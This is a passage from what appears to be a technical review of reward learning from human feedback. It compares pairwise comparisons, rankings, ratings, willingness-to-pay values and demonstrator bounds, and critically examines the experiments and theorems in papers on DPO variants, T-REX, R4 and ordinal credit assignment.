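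This argument applies only when the developer must accept a worse answer to one prompt to get a better answer to another. If the developer could combine A's answer about the dose with B's poem, the order would be enough. The theorem is therefore compatible with the earlier result on order consistency, because best-of-N sampling chooses an answer to each prompt separately. But training a single network to improve some answers may make others worse. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run and found that the loss on 27% of them rose from start to finish, although the average loss fell. They take this as evidence of trade-offs, but some of the increase may instead reflect noisy labels or poor generalization, since models do not train on validation examples.

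The theorem covers only comparisons of answers. A comparison of whole models is also ordinal, and it would settle the choice between A and B directly. If the judge can compare models that randomize, an order can even reveal the relative size of the gaps. For example, if the developer is indifferent between a model that improves the dose answer 10% of the time and one that always improves the poem, the gap for the dose must be ten times the gap for the poem. The theorem therefore gives a reason to rank models, but doing so is difficult in practice. Whitfill and Slocum note that a labeller might need weeks to decide between two models such as GPT-4o and Grok 3.

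### Asking how much an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum instead asked labellers for their willingness to pay, the most they would spend to get the better answer rather than the worse one. Economists use it to measure how much people value goods. Its advantage over a rating scale is that $5 is worth five times as much as $1.

Five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, valued more than 25,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset, though no money changed hands. Some labels value an improvement relative to a reference improvement instead of in money. The labellers reported that stating a value took 6 to 10% longer than only choosing an answer. Each pair in the training data had one labeller. On a small set that several labellers shared, they agreed about 67% of the time.

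Whitfill and Slocum trained models on these values with a variant of DPO that they call cardinal DPO, or CDPO. If $w$ is the value of moving from answer $y$ to answer $y'$, CDPO minimizes

$$\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-w\right)^2,$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to the reference model. Standard DPO pushes the model towards the preferred answer in every pair, while CDPO aims for a difference that matches the stated value. Whitfill and Slocum prove that a reward model trained with the same squared error leads to the most preferred feasible model, provided that the labels cover every pair of answers and state the true differences exactly.

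Whitfill and Slocum's most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for labellers to judge each model as a whole. Over 401 trials, CDPO favoured the labeller's preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for DPO. The two methods disagreed in 48 trials, in which CDPO agreed with the labeller 92% of the time and DPO 33%, with ties counted as agreement for both. So the order of the answers was usually enough, and the strength of the preferences changed the result in about one trial in eight. Whitfill and Slocum also say they piloted several versions of this test and expanded one that looked promising, which may have exaggerated CDPO's advantage.

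A second test replaced the labellers with a reward model. CDPO was trained on the exact difference between the rewards of two answers, and DPO only on which answer had the higher reward. Training with CDPO raised the average reward of the starting model's answers 50% more than training with DPO did. CDPO also did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. This test measures the value of perfect information about preference strength, which human labels cannot provide.

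Whitfill and Slocum trained Mistral-7B, a small open language model, on the human labels. Its win rate against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark was 3.8% with DPO and 5.9% with CDPO. This is a relative increase of 55%, but both rates are very low, and the paper gives no margin of error. Both methods picked the preferred answer in about half of the held-out pairs. Weighting the pairs by willingness to pay raised CDPO's score to 57% and DPO's to 53%. CDPO did better than DPO on pairs that differed in substance but worse on pairs that differed in style.

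The theory predicts this pattern, since CDPO should prioritize the improvements that matter most. But the results depend heavily on $\beta$. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 raised CDPO's unweighted accuracy from 52% to 65%, while DPO's stayed near 50%. Raising it to 0.25 lowered both to 34%, which is worse than guessing. The experiments with real labels are therefore weaker evidence that preference strength matters than the theorem is.

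### Unlimited comparisons and reasoning tasks

Collecting more comparisons, or collecting them during training, would not solve the problem either. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) assume that the judge never errs, that the algorithm can request any comparison at any time, and that data and computing power are unlimited. In their simplified account, pretraining gives a model a set of circuits, or ways of answering, and later training only teaches it which circuit to use for which prompt. The model cannot tell all prompts apart, so it must treat many of them alike.

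Their theorem holds for every pretrained model and every algorithm that learns only from comparisons. If the model has $m$ circuits, and prompts far outnumber both the circuits and the model's internal representations, there are always true rewards for which

$$\frac{\text{expected reward of the best achievable model}}{\text{expected reward of the trained model}} \;\geq\; c\sqrt{m},$$

where $c$ is a constant. Voting theorists call this ratio distortion. In the analogy, the circuits are candidates and the prompts are voters who rank them. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem shows that an algorithm can pick the wrong model, and this one adds how much worse that model can be.

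To prove this, Zhao and colleagues divide the prompts into about $\sqrt{m}$ groups that the model can barely distinguish, each with a different top-ranked circuit. The trained model cannot use all of these circuits often, so it rarely uses at least one of them. Zhao and colleagues then choose rewards that make the resulting loss of reward as large as possible without changing any ranking. In the group where the rarely used circuit ranks first, that circuit has a reward of almost 1 and the others almost 0. For all other prompts, the circuits have nearly equal rewards. With 100 circuits and ten groups that the model cannot distinguish at all, the trained model gets an average reward of about 0.02 per prompt, while a model that used the rarely used circuit would get about 0.11.

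The rewards in this proof are chosen to make the algorithm fail, so the theorem does not show how much a typical training run loses. Zhao and colleagues argue that reasoning tasks come close to this bad case, because a strategy that works well overall can lose most individual comparisons. Suppose a model can solve problems directly or by a careful method that rechecks its steps, and cannot tell in advance which problems are hard. On eight problems out of ten, both methods succeed, and the direct answer scores 1 while the careful one scores 0.9. On the other two, the direct answer scores 0 and the careful one still scores 0.9. The careful method totals 9 and the direct method 8, but the direct answer wins eight of the ten comparisons. If the direct answer scored 0.8 on the two hard problems instead, the labels would be the same, but the direct method would be better, with a total of 9.6.

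To test this, Zhao and colleagues studied backtracking, in which a model returns to an earlier step to check or correct it. Gemini 2.0 Pro, a Google model, classified most of the backtracking in solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 as serving no purpose. Zhao and colleagues conclude that R1 backtracks habitually because it cannot identify when backtracking is necessary. They then took 50 mathematics and reasoning questions and found two correct solutions to each, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini, standing in for a human annotator, chose the solution without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases, both with the instructions from InstructGPT and with a brief request to pick the better answer.

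This is limited evidence that preference training suppresses reasoning. No people judged the solutions, and Zhao and colleagues did not train a model on the preferences. Because both solutions in each pair were correct, the test also excluded problems that can be solved only by backtracking. For mathematics and code, developers can often check answers automatically, without needing preferences. The argument matters more for tasks such as research reports and trip planning, where people have to judge the result.

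Zhao and colleagues suggest several remedies. Developers could instruct annotators to reward backtracking, but that works only if the developers already know which behaviour to encourage. Annotators could also call a tie unless one answer is much better, which works if success is close to all or nothing. In the example above, the eight narrow wins would become ties, and the two large wins for the careful method would decide the result. The most general remedy is to add a few cardinal judgments. Zhao and colleagues cite a theorem that keeping distortion below a constant requires no more than a number of these judgments proportional to $\log^2 m$. But the theorem is about ordinary elections, in which one candidate wins for all voters, whereas a language model can use different circuits for different prompts.

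Comparisons can also hide differences in how strongly people prefer an answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) defines welfare as the average reward across annotators and points out that populations with different welfare can produce the same comparisons. If 60% of annotators slightly prefer one answer and 40% strongly prefer the other, the majority's choice gives lower welfare than the minority's, but it would give higher welfare if all the preferences were equally strong.

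### What judges' errors reveal

The main reply to these results is that real judges make errors, and under the Bradley–Terry model the size of a reward gap can be inferred from how often they do. In the two-prompt example, if A wins nearly every time on the dose and B wins 73% of the time on the poem, A is better overall. If these win rates are swapped, B is better. The answers are ranked the same way in both cases but win at different rates, so Whitfill and Slocum's proof does not apply.

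*Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (2025) describes the Bradley–Terry model's sensitivity to reward scale as a limitation. Multiplying all rewards by 10 leaves their order unchanged but changes the choice probabilities. This sensitivity is an advantage for learning the size of a gap between rewards, because the probabilities then carry information about scale.

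There is also evidence from people that comparisons can recover quantities. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to either score items directly or compare them in pairs. Each comparison carried less information than a score, but was less noisy and usually quicker to give. When the noise in the comparisons was low enough, estimates made from them with the Bradley–Terry model or a similar one had smaller errors than estimates made from the scores.

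The reply is weaker when each pair has only one label, as Whitfill and Slocum say is typical of real datasets, because one label cannot show how often judges would choose each answer. But a reward model can combine information from many similar pairs, so it does not necessarily need repeated labels for the same one. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested learning from 300,000 simulated Bradley–Terry labels, each drawn once and then kept fixed. Noise made 33.6% of them differ from the true order. The scaling trend that the paper's theory predicts still appeared, with a slightly looser fit, though the paper suggests that noisy labels may require more data. Learning from single labels can therefore still work if the noise follows the Bradley–Terry model. The experiment cannot show whether human errors follow that model, because the model generated the labels.

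Large gaps are harder to measure this way, because judges are nearly unanimous about all of them. Comparing intermediate answers could help. A chain of ten pairs, each with a gap of 1, would reveal a total gap of 10 if suitable answers exist and judges' errors follow the model along the whole chain. If judges never err, both impossibility results apply in full.

The most serious objection is that judges' errors may depend on how easy a difference is to notice instead of how much it matters. Whitfill and Slocum compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly every judge would prefer the corrected version in both cases, so a Bradley–Terry model would assign both improvements equal importance. But if a medical error is so subtle that 45% of judges miss it and choose the wrong answer, the model will estimate a small gap in quality, however harmful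 the error is. Repeating the question would make this estimate more precise without correcting it.

Zhao and colleagues add that the learner needs to know in advance how errors relate to rewards. They prove a second theorem for judges who prefer answer $i$ to answer $j$ with probability

$$\frac{u_i}{u_i+u_j},$$

where $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the true rewards of the two answers. Such judges prefer an answer worth 0.9 to one worth 0.1 exactly as often as they prefer one worth 0.09 to one worth 0.01, which is 90% of the time. The gap is ten times larger in the first pair. Multiplying all the rewards for one prompt by ten therefore leaves the choice frequencies unchanged but makes the prompt ten times more important. Even with unlimited data from such judges, the worst-case distortion grows in proportion to $m$. This is faster than in the noiseless theorem because the noiseless one holds even when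 the rewards for each prompt must add up to 1, and this one lets some prompts be worth more in total than others.

This second theorem refutes the reply for only one kind of noise. The reply still holds under the usual Bradley–Terry model, in which choice probabilities depend on differences between the true rewards. Under that model, enough well-connected comparisons recover those differences, as *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* and other work that Zhao and colleagues cite had suggested.

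Whitfill and Slocum argue that the Bradley–Terry model does not fit their data, because it implies a logistic distribution of willingness to pay and they found a distribution with a sharper peak and thinner tails. This finding does not contradict the model, which makes an assumption about the noise in choices for a given pair but allows the values of different pairs to have any distribution. They also found that CDPO predicted held-out willingness to pay with 56% less squared error than DPO. This suggests that the values contain information that DPO did not recover from the order, but CDPO had the advantage of training on willingness-to-pay labels. The strength of the reply depends on whether people choose an answer more consistently when the improvement matters more to them, which neither paper tests.

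### Bounds on how far demonstrators fall short

A developer could also add numerical information about each demonstrator without asking for the value of each answer. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assign each demonstrator an upper limit on how far its expected return falls short of the best possible. This limit is coarse, but it is a number rather than a rank, so it can describe demonstrators that a ranking cannot separate, such as two equally skilled people with different specialities.

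For each demonstrator $k$, let $d_k$ be the discounted share of time it spends on each combination of state and action. Its return under a reward $r$, suitably scaled, is then $r\cdot d_k$. If $\epsilon_k$ is its declared bound, the feasible reward set contains every reward that satisfies

$$\max_{d}\; r\cdot d - r\cdot d_k \leq \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every demonstrator } k,$$

where the maximum is over all behaviours that are possible in the environment. The rewards must be non-negative and add up to 1, which fixes their scale. Each demonstrator rules out the rewards under which it would look worse than its bound allows, and the learner keeps the intersection, the rewards that no demonstrator rules out.

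Suppose one demonstrator always takes action 1 and can fall short of the best action's reward by at most 0.2, while another always takes action 2 and can fall short by at most 0.5. Rewards of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 for three possible actions are not feasible, because the first demonstrator would fall short by 0.3. Rewards of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 are feasible. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of feasible rewards, and it shrinks the set exactly when some rewards in it would make the new demonstrator fall short by more than its bound.

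Kim and colleagues measure success by the worst shortfall that any remaining reward would assign to the truly optimal policy. If this shortfall is zero, that policy is optimal under every reward in the set. Their first recovery theorem states that the shortfall is at most

$$\min_{(d,\epsilon)} \big\{\|d-d^*\|_1+\epsilon\big\},$$

where $d^*$ is the optimal behaviour and the minimum is over all weighted averages of the demonstrators and their bounds. If some average differs from the optimal behaviour by 0.1 and has a bound of 0.05, the shortfall is at most 0.15. This guarantee is useful only if the demonstrators, taken together, come close to optimal behaviour.

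The second recovery theorem relies on coverage instead of closeness to optimal. To keep the shortfall below $\delta$, the data must include, for each badly wrong reward, a demonstrator that rules it out. Under some correct reward, this demonstrator's shortfall must be within $\delta$ of its declared bound. Moving from the correct reward to the wrong one must also raise the optimal policy's return by more than it raises the demonstrator's. Under the wrong reward, the demonstrator's shortfall then exceeds its bound, so that reward is not feasible. A finite number of demonstrators can cover all the wrong rewards, even if no demonstrator is close to optimal.

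Both theorems require bounds that do not exclude the correct rewards, and the second also requires some of those bounds to be nearly exact. If a demonstrator falls short by 0.3, a bound of 0.1 rules out the true reward, while a bound of 1 rules out nothing. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that developers may not know suitable bounds, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. This approach requires some other way to measure performance.

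They also argue that rankings can fail where bounds succeed. They construct data for which the first theorem guarantees a shortfall as small as desired, while a ranking-based estimator like T-REX stays wrong by a constant amount. In their example, one demonstrator always takes the best action, two nearly always take a second action, and the last always takes the worst. The estimator learns that each of the first three is better than the last. Two of these comparisons favor the second action and only one favors the best. The rewards must add up to 1, so the estimator gives the second action all the reward and the best action none.

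However, the estimator's data do not show that the best demonstrator is better than the other two. Adding one comparison between the best demonstrator and either of the others makes the estimator give the best action the highest reward, and a complete ranking would include that comparison. The feasible-set method, by contrast, is given a bound of zero for the best demonstrator, which implies that this demonstrator is optimal. The proposition therefore shows that an incomplete set of comparisons can mislead the estimator, but not that a complete ranking would. Kim and colleagues prove a similar result for maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (MaxEnt), which looks for the reward that makes the demonstrators' actions most probable. They show that enough bad demonstrators can outweigh a good one.

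Kim and colleagues ran their experiments on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that move the agent to another cell. In one version, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so quality improved with the number of demonstrators. In the other, each demonstrator knew a single, different portal, so only coverage improved. The table gives the optimal policy's shortfall under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

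| Demonstrators | Method | Shortfall with 1 | Shortfall with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing quality | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasing quality | MaxEnt | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Increasing coverage only | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Increasing coverage only | MaxEnt | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second version supports the coverage theorem, since the feasible-set method nearly recovered a suitable reward from demonstrators who each knew one portal in 20. The experiment does not show that bounds are better than rankings, because Kim and colleagues left out the ranking-based method. They state that it performed worse and needed a strict order, but they report no figures for it, and it could have used the natural order in the version with increasing quality. They also gave every demonstrator the same bound, 0.1, so the feasible-set method succeeded without information about which demonstrators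 were better.

The language-model experiment used arithmetic problems that required one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five artificial demonstrators could use one tool and wrote a placeholder for the others. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to score solutions, then tested how often it scored the correct solution above one with a single wrong tool name. With the feasible-set method, this rate rose from 64% with one demonstrator to 75% with five. MaxEnt averaged 32%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The experiment did not train a policy on the scores.

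Even correct bounds leave some useless rewards in the feasible set. For example, a reward that gives every action the same value satisfies any bound because it makes all policies optimal. To avoid such rewards, Kim and colleagues choose the feasible reward that most separates the demonstrators from a baseline policy known to be much worse, which reintroduces a coarse ranking. They also show how to add comparisons between demonstrators when the minimum difference in their returns is known. These minimum differences add up, so if one demonstrator beats a second by at least 0.1 and the second beats a third by at least 0.2, the reward must separate the first from the third by at least 0.3. A ranking alone gives no minimum difference, so it still permits rewards that are almost the same for every action.

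## Control experiments that set rankings and ratings against pairwise comparisons

Control tasks with a known reward are convenient for testing whether coarse judgments can replace many comparisons. However, the best-known early experiments with rankings mainly compared learning from rankings with imitation.

### Ranked demonstrations

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, designed T-REX to outperform the demonstrations it learns from. It has four steps:

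1. Someone ranks a few demonstrations from worst to best. For each of eight Atari games, the experiment used 12 recorded games, played by an agent at different stages of its training.
2. A program cuts snippets out of the demonstrations and pairs them, labelling the snippet from the higher-ranked demonstration as better. Twelve demonstrations form only 66 pairs, but for most games the program drew 6,000 pairs of snippets, each 50 to 100 observations long.
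3. A neural network learns to assign rewards to observations so that the better snippet in each pair has the higher total. The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss.
4. The reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO trains a new policy on the learned reward.

Some snippet labels are wrong, because a bad game can contain a good stretch. Brown and colleagues also made the snippet from the better game start no earlier than the snippet from the worse one. This improved the results, probably in part because it teaches the network that reward should rise as a game progresses. The learned reward relies on that assumption about time as well as on the ranking.

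The main experiment ranked the demonstrations by their true scores. In a second experiment, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged the same demonstrations. The table shows the results of both.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Accuracy of workers' labels | T-REX, workers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
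| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 3 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

With the true ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled that demonstration's score in four. These scores come from the best of three training runs, so a typical run would do worse. A high score also doesn't prove that the network learned the right reward. In Q\*bert, the learned reward tracked the true score poorly, but the policy did well because it found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge of the board.

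The results were more mixed for simulated robots, which were scored by distance travelled. T-REX used nine poor demonstrations of Hopper, a one-legged robot, to raise the best distance from 3.7 to 15.1, close to the 15.9 that PPO reached with the true reward. But with 40 demonstrations of Ant, a four-legged robot, T-REX reached only 7.3, well below the best demonstration's 54.6.

To test how well T-REX tolerates ranking errors, Brown and colleagues repeatedly swapped adjacent demonstrations in the Hopper ranking. T-REX tolerated up to about 15% of the pairs being in the wrong order, or five of 36. These errors were mild because swapping neighbours mostly misorders demonstrations of similar quality. The workers' errors were more frequent, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. Label accuracy did not predict success well, since T-REX succeeded in Beam Rider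 with 63% of the labels correct and failed in Pong with 80%.

Brown and colleagues also ranked the robot demonstrations without a judge. They ordered them by when the learning agent had produced them, assuming that it was improving. On most tasks, the resulting policies were comparable to those learned from the true ranking, which suggests that a rough order can be enough.

These results do not show that a ranking can replace detailed comparisons. The workers compared the 12 demonstrations two at a time rather than ranking them, with six labels for each pair, or about 400 judgments per game. The main baselines were imitation methods, which copy the demonstrator and so rarely do better. Brown and colleagues contrast their 66 pairs with the 3,400 simulated comparisons that Ibarz and colleagues used in 2018. T-REX scored higher in three of the seven games on which both methods were tested and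 lower in four. But the 2018 method started from demonstrations that were on average 38 times better, had access to the demonstrator's actions and used a different learning algorithm, so the ratio of 66 to 3,400 does not measure how many comparisons the ranking saved.

### "Weak" preferences

Cao, Wong and Lin (2020), in *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried a different way to reduce the number of comparisons. Standard comparisons let the labeller answer left, right or equal, whereas Cao and colleagues allowed any number from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for no preference. These labels contain more detail than ordinary comparisons because they can express "weak" preferences, which fall between equal and absolute.

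In tests on five simulated robots with 1,400 labels each, policies trained on these numbers earned more reward than those trained on ordinary comparisons, except on Hopper, where the two were similar. The algorithm computes the labels from the true reward, although Cao and colleagues describe them as human inputs.

The algorithm also bases each label only on how good the better segment is, so the label doesn't measure the strength of the preference. If rewards run from 0 to 10, a preference for a segment worth 10 over one worth 9.9 gets the strongest possible label, while a preference for a segment worth 1 over one worth 0 gets a label of only 0.55. The improvement may therefore come from information about absolute quality, which is closer to a rating than to a graded comparison.

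Cao and colleagues tried to save labels by training a regression model on some of them and using it to predict the rest. When they replaced 30% of the 1,400 labels with predictions, leaving 980 to collect, performance stayed similar or improved on four of the five robots and fell on Cheetah. They estimate that this saves seven minutes per experiment, at one second per label. When they replaced half the labels, performance dropped to about the level of ordinary PPO. Training on 700 labels without predictions had generally done better than PPO, so the predicted labels probably did harm. Cao and colleagues did not report results from training on the 980 labels alone, which would show whether the predictions helped or the other 420 labels were redundant.

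### Quality classes as ranks

A person rating trajectories watches them one at a time and puts each in a class such as "bad", "neutral" or "good". *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) treats these classes as ordinal targets, so a "good" trajectory must have a higher return than a "neutral" one, but by no particular amount.

Their method, R4, draws one trajectory from each of the $n$ classes, predicts the return of each with the reward model, and ranks the predictions from 0 to $n-1$. The loss is the mean squared difference between the predicted rank $\hat R$ and the class $c$ that the person chose:

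$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\big(\hat R(\tau_i) - c(\tau_i)\big)^2.$$

Suppose three trajectories belong to classes 1, 2 and 0, and the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is $(1+0+1)/3 \approx 0.67$. The loss would be zero if the predicted order were right, however far apart the predicted returns were.

Ordinary ranks are whole numbers, so they usually stay the same when the reward model changes slightly, which leaves no gradient for training. R4 therefore uses soft ranks, which vary smoothly with the predicted returns. Predicted returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5 might get soft ranks of 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5 instead of the ordinary ranks 1, 0 and 2.

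The earlier method RbRL (rating-based reinforcement learning, 2024) gives each class a band of returns and pushes the return of every trajectory in the class towards the middle of that band. Kharyal and colleagues prove that this can exclude the person's true reward, which may well place trajectories elsewhere in the band. For R4, they prove that the rewards with the lowest loss are exactly those that give every trajectory in a higher class a higher return than every trajectory in a lower class. No other loss could narrow this set without further assumptions.

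The proof assumes that the ratings contain no errors, that the model can represent the true reward, and that the soft ranks are nearly exact. The soft ranks may be off by up to 0.45 with three classes and by up to 0.31 with ten. In a separate analysis of noisy ratings, which leaves out the randomness in how trajectories are sampled, R4 still recovers the right order if better trajectories get higher ratings on average.

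R4 may still leave a large set of rewards indistinguishable. In the earlier robot example, suppose the judge rates trajectories $A$ and $B$ as good and $C$ as bad. Every ratio $w_1/w_2$ above 1 fits these ratings, but $B$ is better than $A$ only if the ratio is below 2. The ratings therefore don't determine which of the two good trajectories the robot should choose, whereas the full ranking did.

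Kharyal and colleagues tested R4 against RbRL and three methods that learn from pairwise comparisons. PEBBLE explores before collecting any feedback, and relabels its past experience whenever the reward model changes. SURF adds semi-supervised learning and data augmentation, and QPA collects comparisons of behaviour close to the current policy's. A simulated labeller gave all the feedback, and each method had five training runs per task. The table shows the mean final return, measured with the true reward.

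| Task | R4 (ratings) | RbRL (ratings) | PEBBLE (pairs) | SURF (pairs) | QPA (pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 737 | 77 | 246 | 367 | 627 |
| Walker-stand | 594 | 239 | 154 | 293 | 215 |
| Cheetah-run | 748 | 111 | 464 | 496 | 502 |
| Quadruped-walk | 501 | 438 | 107 | 142 | 59 |
| Quadruped-run | 451 | 467 | 215 | 120 | 63 |
| Humanoid-stand | 537 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

R4 had a higher mean than all three pairwise methods on every task. Kharyal and colleagues report that its final return was significantly higher than those of all four other methods on four tasks. But their p-values for final returns match the means and spreads only if each method had about 50 observations, so they seem to have treated several measurements from the same training run as independent. Most of the gaps are large anyway, but the one between R4 and QPA on Walker-walk could be due to chance. They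 also report that R4 learned significantly faster than every other method on three tasks, but their tables and corrected significance threshold support this only for Humanoid-stand.

Like R4, RbRL learned from ratings, but it did worse than all three pairwise methods on Walker-walk and Cheetah-run, so ratings are not better feedback in themselves. How the algorithm used the ratings mattered at least as much as the choice between ratings and comparisons. R4 had its own rules for when to ask for ratings and which trajectories to show. The competing methods did not improve when given R4's schedule. When Kharyal and colleagues removed R4's rules on three tasks, it did about as well on two of them.

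A more accurate reward did not always produce a better policy. On Cheetah-run, the rank agreement between R4's reward and the true reward was 0.60 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.81 to 0.88 for the three pairwise methods. R4's policy still obtained about 50% more reward than theirs.

In a further study, eight people rated clips of two simulated robots, Reacher and Hopper. Participants chose how many rating classes to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. Each reward model learned from 100 of one participant's ratings. R4 did better than RbRL on both robots, with an average return on Hopper of 1,410 against 724. It did only slightly worse with these ratings than with simulated ones. Participants rated the workload at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. Nobody gave pairwise comparisons, so the study doesn't show whether comparisons would have been harder or would have led to worse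 policies.

### Equal budgets and equal effort

The simulated experiments gave each method the same feedback budget, counting each rating or comparison as one unit. But as Kharyal and colleagues point out, a person would have to assess twice as many trajectories for the comparisons as for the same number of ratings, because each comparison involves two trajectories.

This makes R4's result more impressive as a saving of effort, but each rating also contained more information than a comparison. On Walker-walk, the simulated labeller began with 16 classes and later merged them into 10. A choice among 10 classes can convey 3.3 bits, while a comparison can convey at most one. The next table extends this calculation to rankings of several items, using the same assumptions as the earlier count of bits in a ranking.

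| 100 answers of this kind | Items shown | Maximum information | Bits per item shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two | 200 | 100 bits | 0.5 |
| Rating in 4 classes | 100 | 200 bits | 2.0 |
| Rating in 10 classes | 100 | 332 bits | 3.3 |
| Ranking of three | 300 | 258 bits | 0.9 |
| Ranking of five | 500 | 691 bits | 1.4 |

By this count ratings are by far the most efficient, but the maximum is hard for a person to reach. A rater who uses only the middle of the scale, or whose standards shift between the first clip and the hundredth, conveys much less. Several participants in the R4 study used their classes very unevenly, and some put only one trajectory in a class. Ranking five items also takes more thought than looking at them. None of these experiments gave each format the same amount of a person's time, which a fair comparison would require.

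### Ranking several images at once

Long rankings are less of a burden when a model does the labelling. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Luna ranked pictures of a simulated robot arm by progress on the task. The experiment compared rankings of three, four and five images with ordinary pairwise comparisons. Each method collected 728 answers, four in each of 182 rounds.

The listwise reward models were trained on whole rankings using the Plackett–Luce model. The table gives the success rate at the end of training, with the standard error over five runs.

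| Feedback | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 89 ± 5% | 39 ± 21% | 38 ± 16% |
| Rankings of three | 74 ± 11% | 40 ± 16% | 22 ± 6% |
| Rankings of four | 86 ± 4% | 48 ± 19% | 41 ± 18% |
| Rankings of five | 81 ± 10% | 54 ± 13% | 26 ± 6% |
| True reward | 86 ± 10% | 100 ± 0% | 88 ± 8% |

Longer rankings did not produce consistently better policies, even though 728 rankings of five imply 7,280 pairs, ten times as many as the pairwise method received. They also showed the model 3,640 images instead of 1,456. The extra pairs may have been redundant, or the model may have made more mistakes when ranking more images, but five runs are too few to tell. On Door Close, rankings of five beat pairs by 15 points, which is less than the standard error of the pairwise result alone.

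Splitting each ranking into pairs and training on those made no detectable difference either. The largest gap was on Button Press with rankings of five, where the Plackett–Luce version succeeded in 26% of attempts and the version with split rankings in 7%. That gap was significant before correction for multiple tests ($p=0.045$) but not after ($p=0.41$).

In a smaller test, a single ranking of three images per round replaced four pairwise queries. The success rate on Drawer Open was 49% with the ranking and 89% with the pairs, but the difference was not significant ($p=0.09$). The single ranking needed a quarter as many queries but was unreliable, with success rates in individual runs ranging from 0% to 85%.

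The three tasks were also a favourable selection, because the experimenters needed several attempts to find tasks and camera angles that the model could judge. The model struggled with grasping. On Door Close and Button Press, the gap between the learned rewards and the true reward is much larger than any gap between rankings and pairwise comparisons, so the feedback format was probably not the main obstacle.

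### Comparisons without a reward model

All the methods above turn human or simulated judgments into a reward. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, instead trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Credit assignment means working out which actions led to a good or bad outcome.

Yu's method runs eight trajectories from the same starting state. At chosen moments, the labeller compares every pair of trajectories still running on what happens from that moment to the end. The label $c^{ij}$ is 1 if trajectory $i$ does better than $j$, −1 if it does worse and 0 for a tie. With $m$ trajectories still running, the action that trajectory $i$ takes at that moment gets the advantage

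$$\hat A^i = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j \neq i} c^{ij}.$$

If a trajectory does better than five of the seven others and worse than two, its advantage is 3/7. PPO then makes actions with positive advantages more likely. A second version adds a critic, a network that learns from the same comparisons how promising each state is. This version subtracts the result predicted from the states alone, so that an action gets no credit for a good position it didn't create.

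Yu compared both versions against a reward model trained on the same comparisons from a simulated labeller, with ten training runs per method on each task. The table gives the final return with a 95% confidence interval, and the share of comparisons that the reward model reproduced.

| Task | Direct | Direct, with critic | Reward model | Share reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,481 ± 162 | 2,196 ± 523 | 2,371 ± 690 | 99% |
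| Hopper | 1,881 ± 414 | 2,114 ± 171 | 1,827 ± 162 | 100% |
| LunarLander | 262 ± 4 | 258 ± 12 | 205 ± 11 | 70% |
| Acrobot | −128 ± 94 | −86 ± 3 | −208 ± 110 | 80% |

The reward model did significantly worse only on LunarLander, where it reproduced just 70% of the comparisons. So the comparisons could be useful without a learned reward. Accuracy can also be a misleading measure. On HalfCheetah, the reward model reproduced 99% of the comparisons, but PPO earned 2,371 with it and 4,488 with the true reward.

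To isolate the effect of discarding the size of the rewards, Yu ran a similar algorithm, GRPO, that used numerical returns at the same moments. No difference between the two was significant, but the runs varied so much that only LunarLander gave positive evidence of equal performance. When outcomes are random, rankings can still favor an action with a lower average reward. Suppose one action always earns 0, and another earns 1 nine times in ten and −20 otherwise. The second wins 90% of comparisons but averages −1.1. In a test with this kind of choice, all 20 runs trained on comparisons chose an option with a lower average reward.

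Many of the comparisons were redundant. The version without a critic kept its full return on LunarLander and 99% of it on HalfCheetah when the labeller compared all pairs only at every tenth step, using about 10% of the labels. The choice of comparisons mattered more than their number. When the labeller compared each trajectory with only one other at every step, which took about 15% of the labels, the HalfCheetah return fell to 81% of its full value. The version with a critic needed more data and kept only 77% of its HalfCheetah return with a tenth of the labels.

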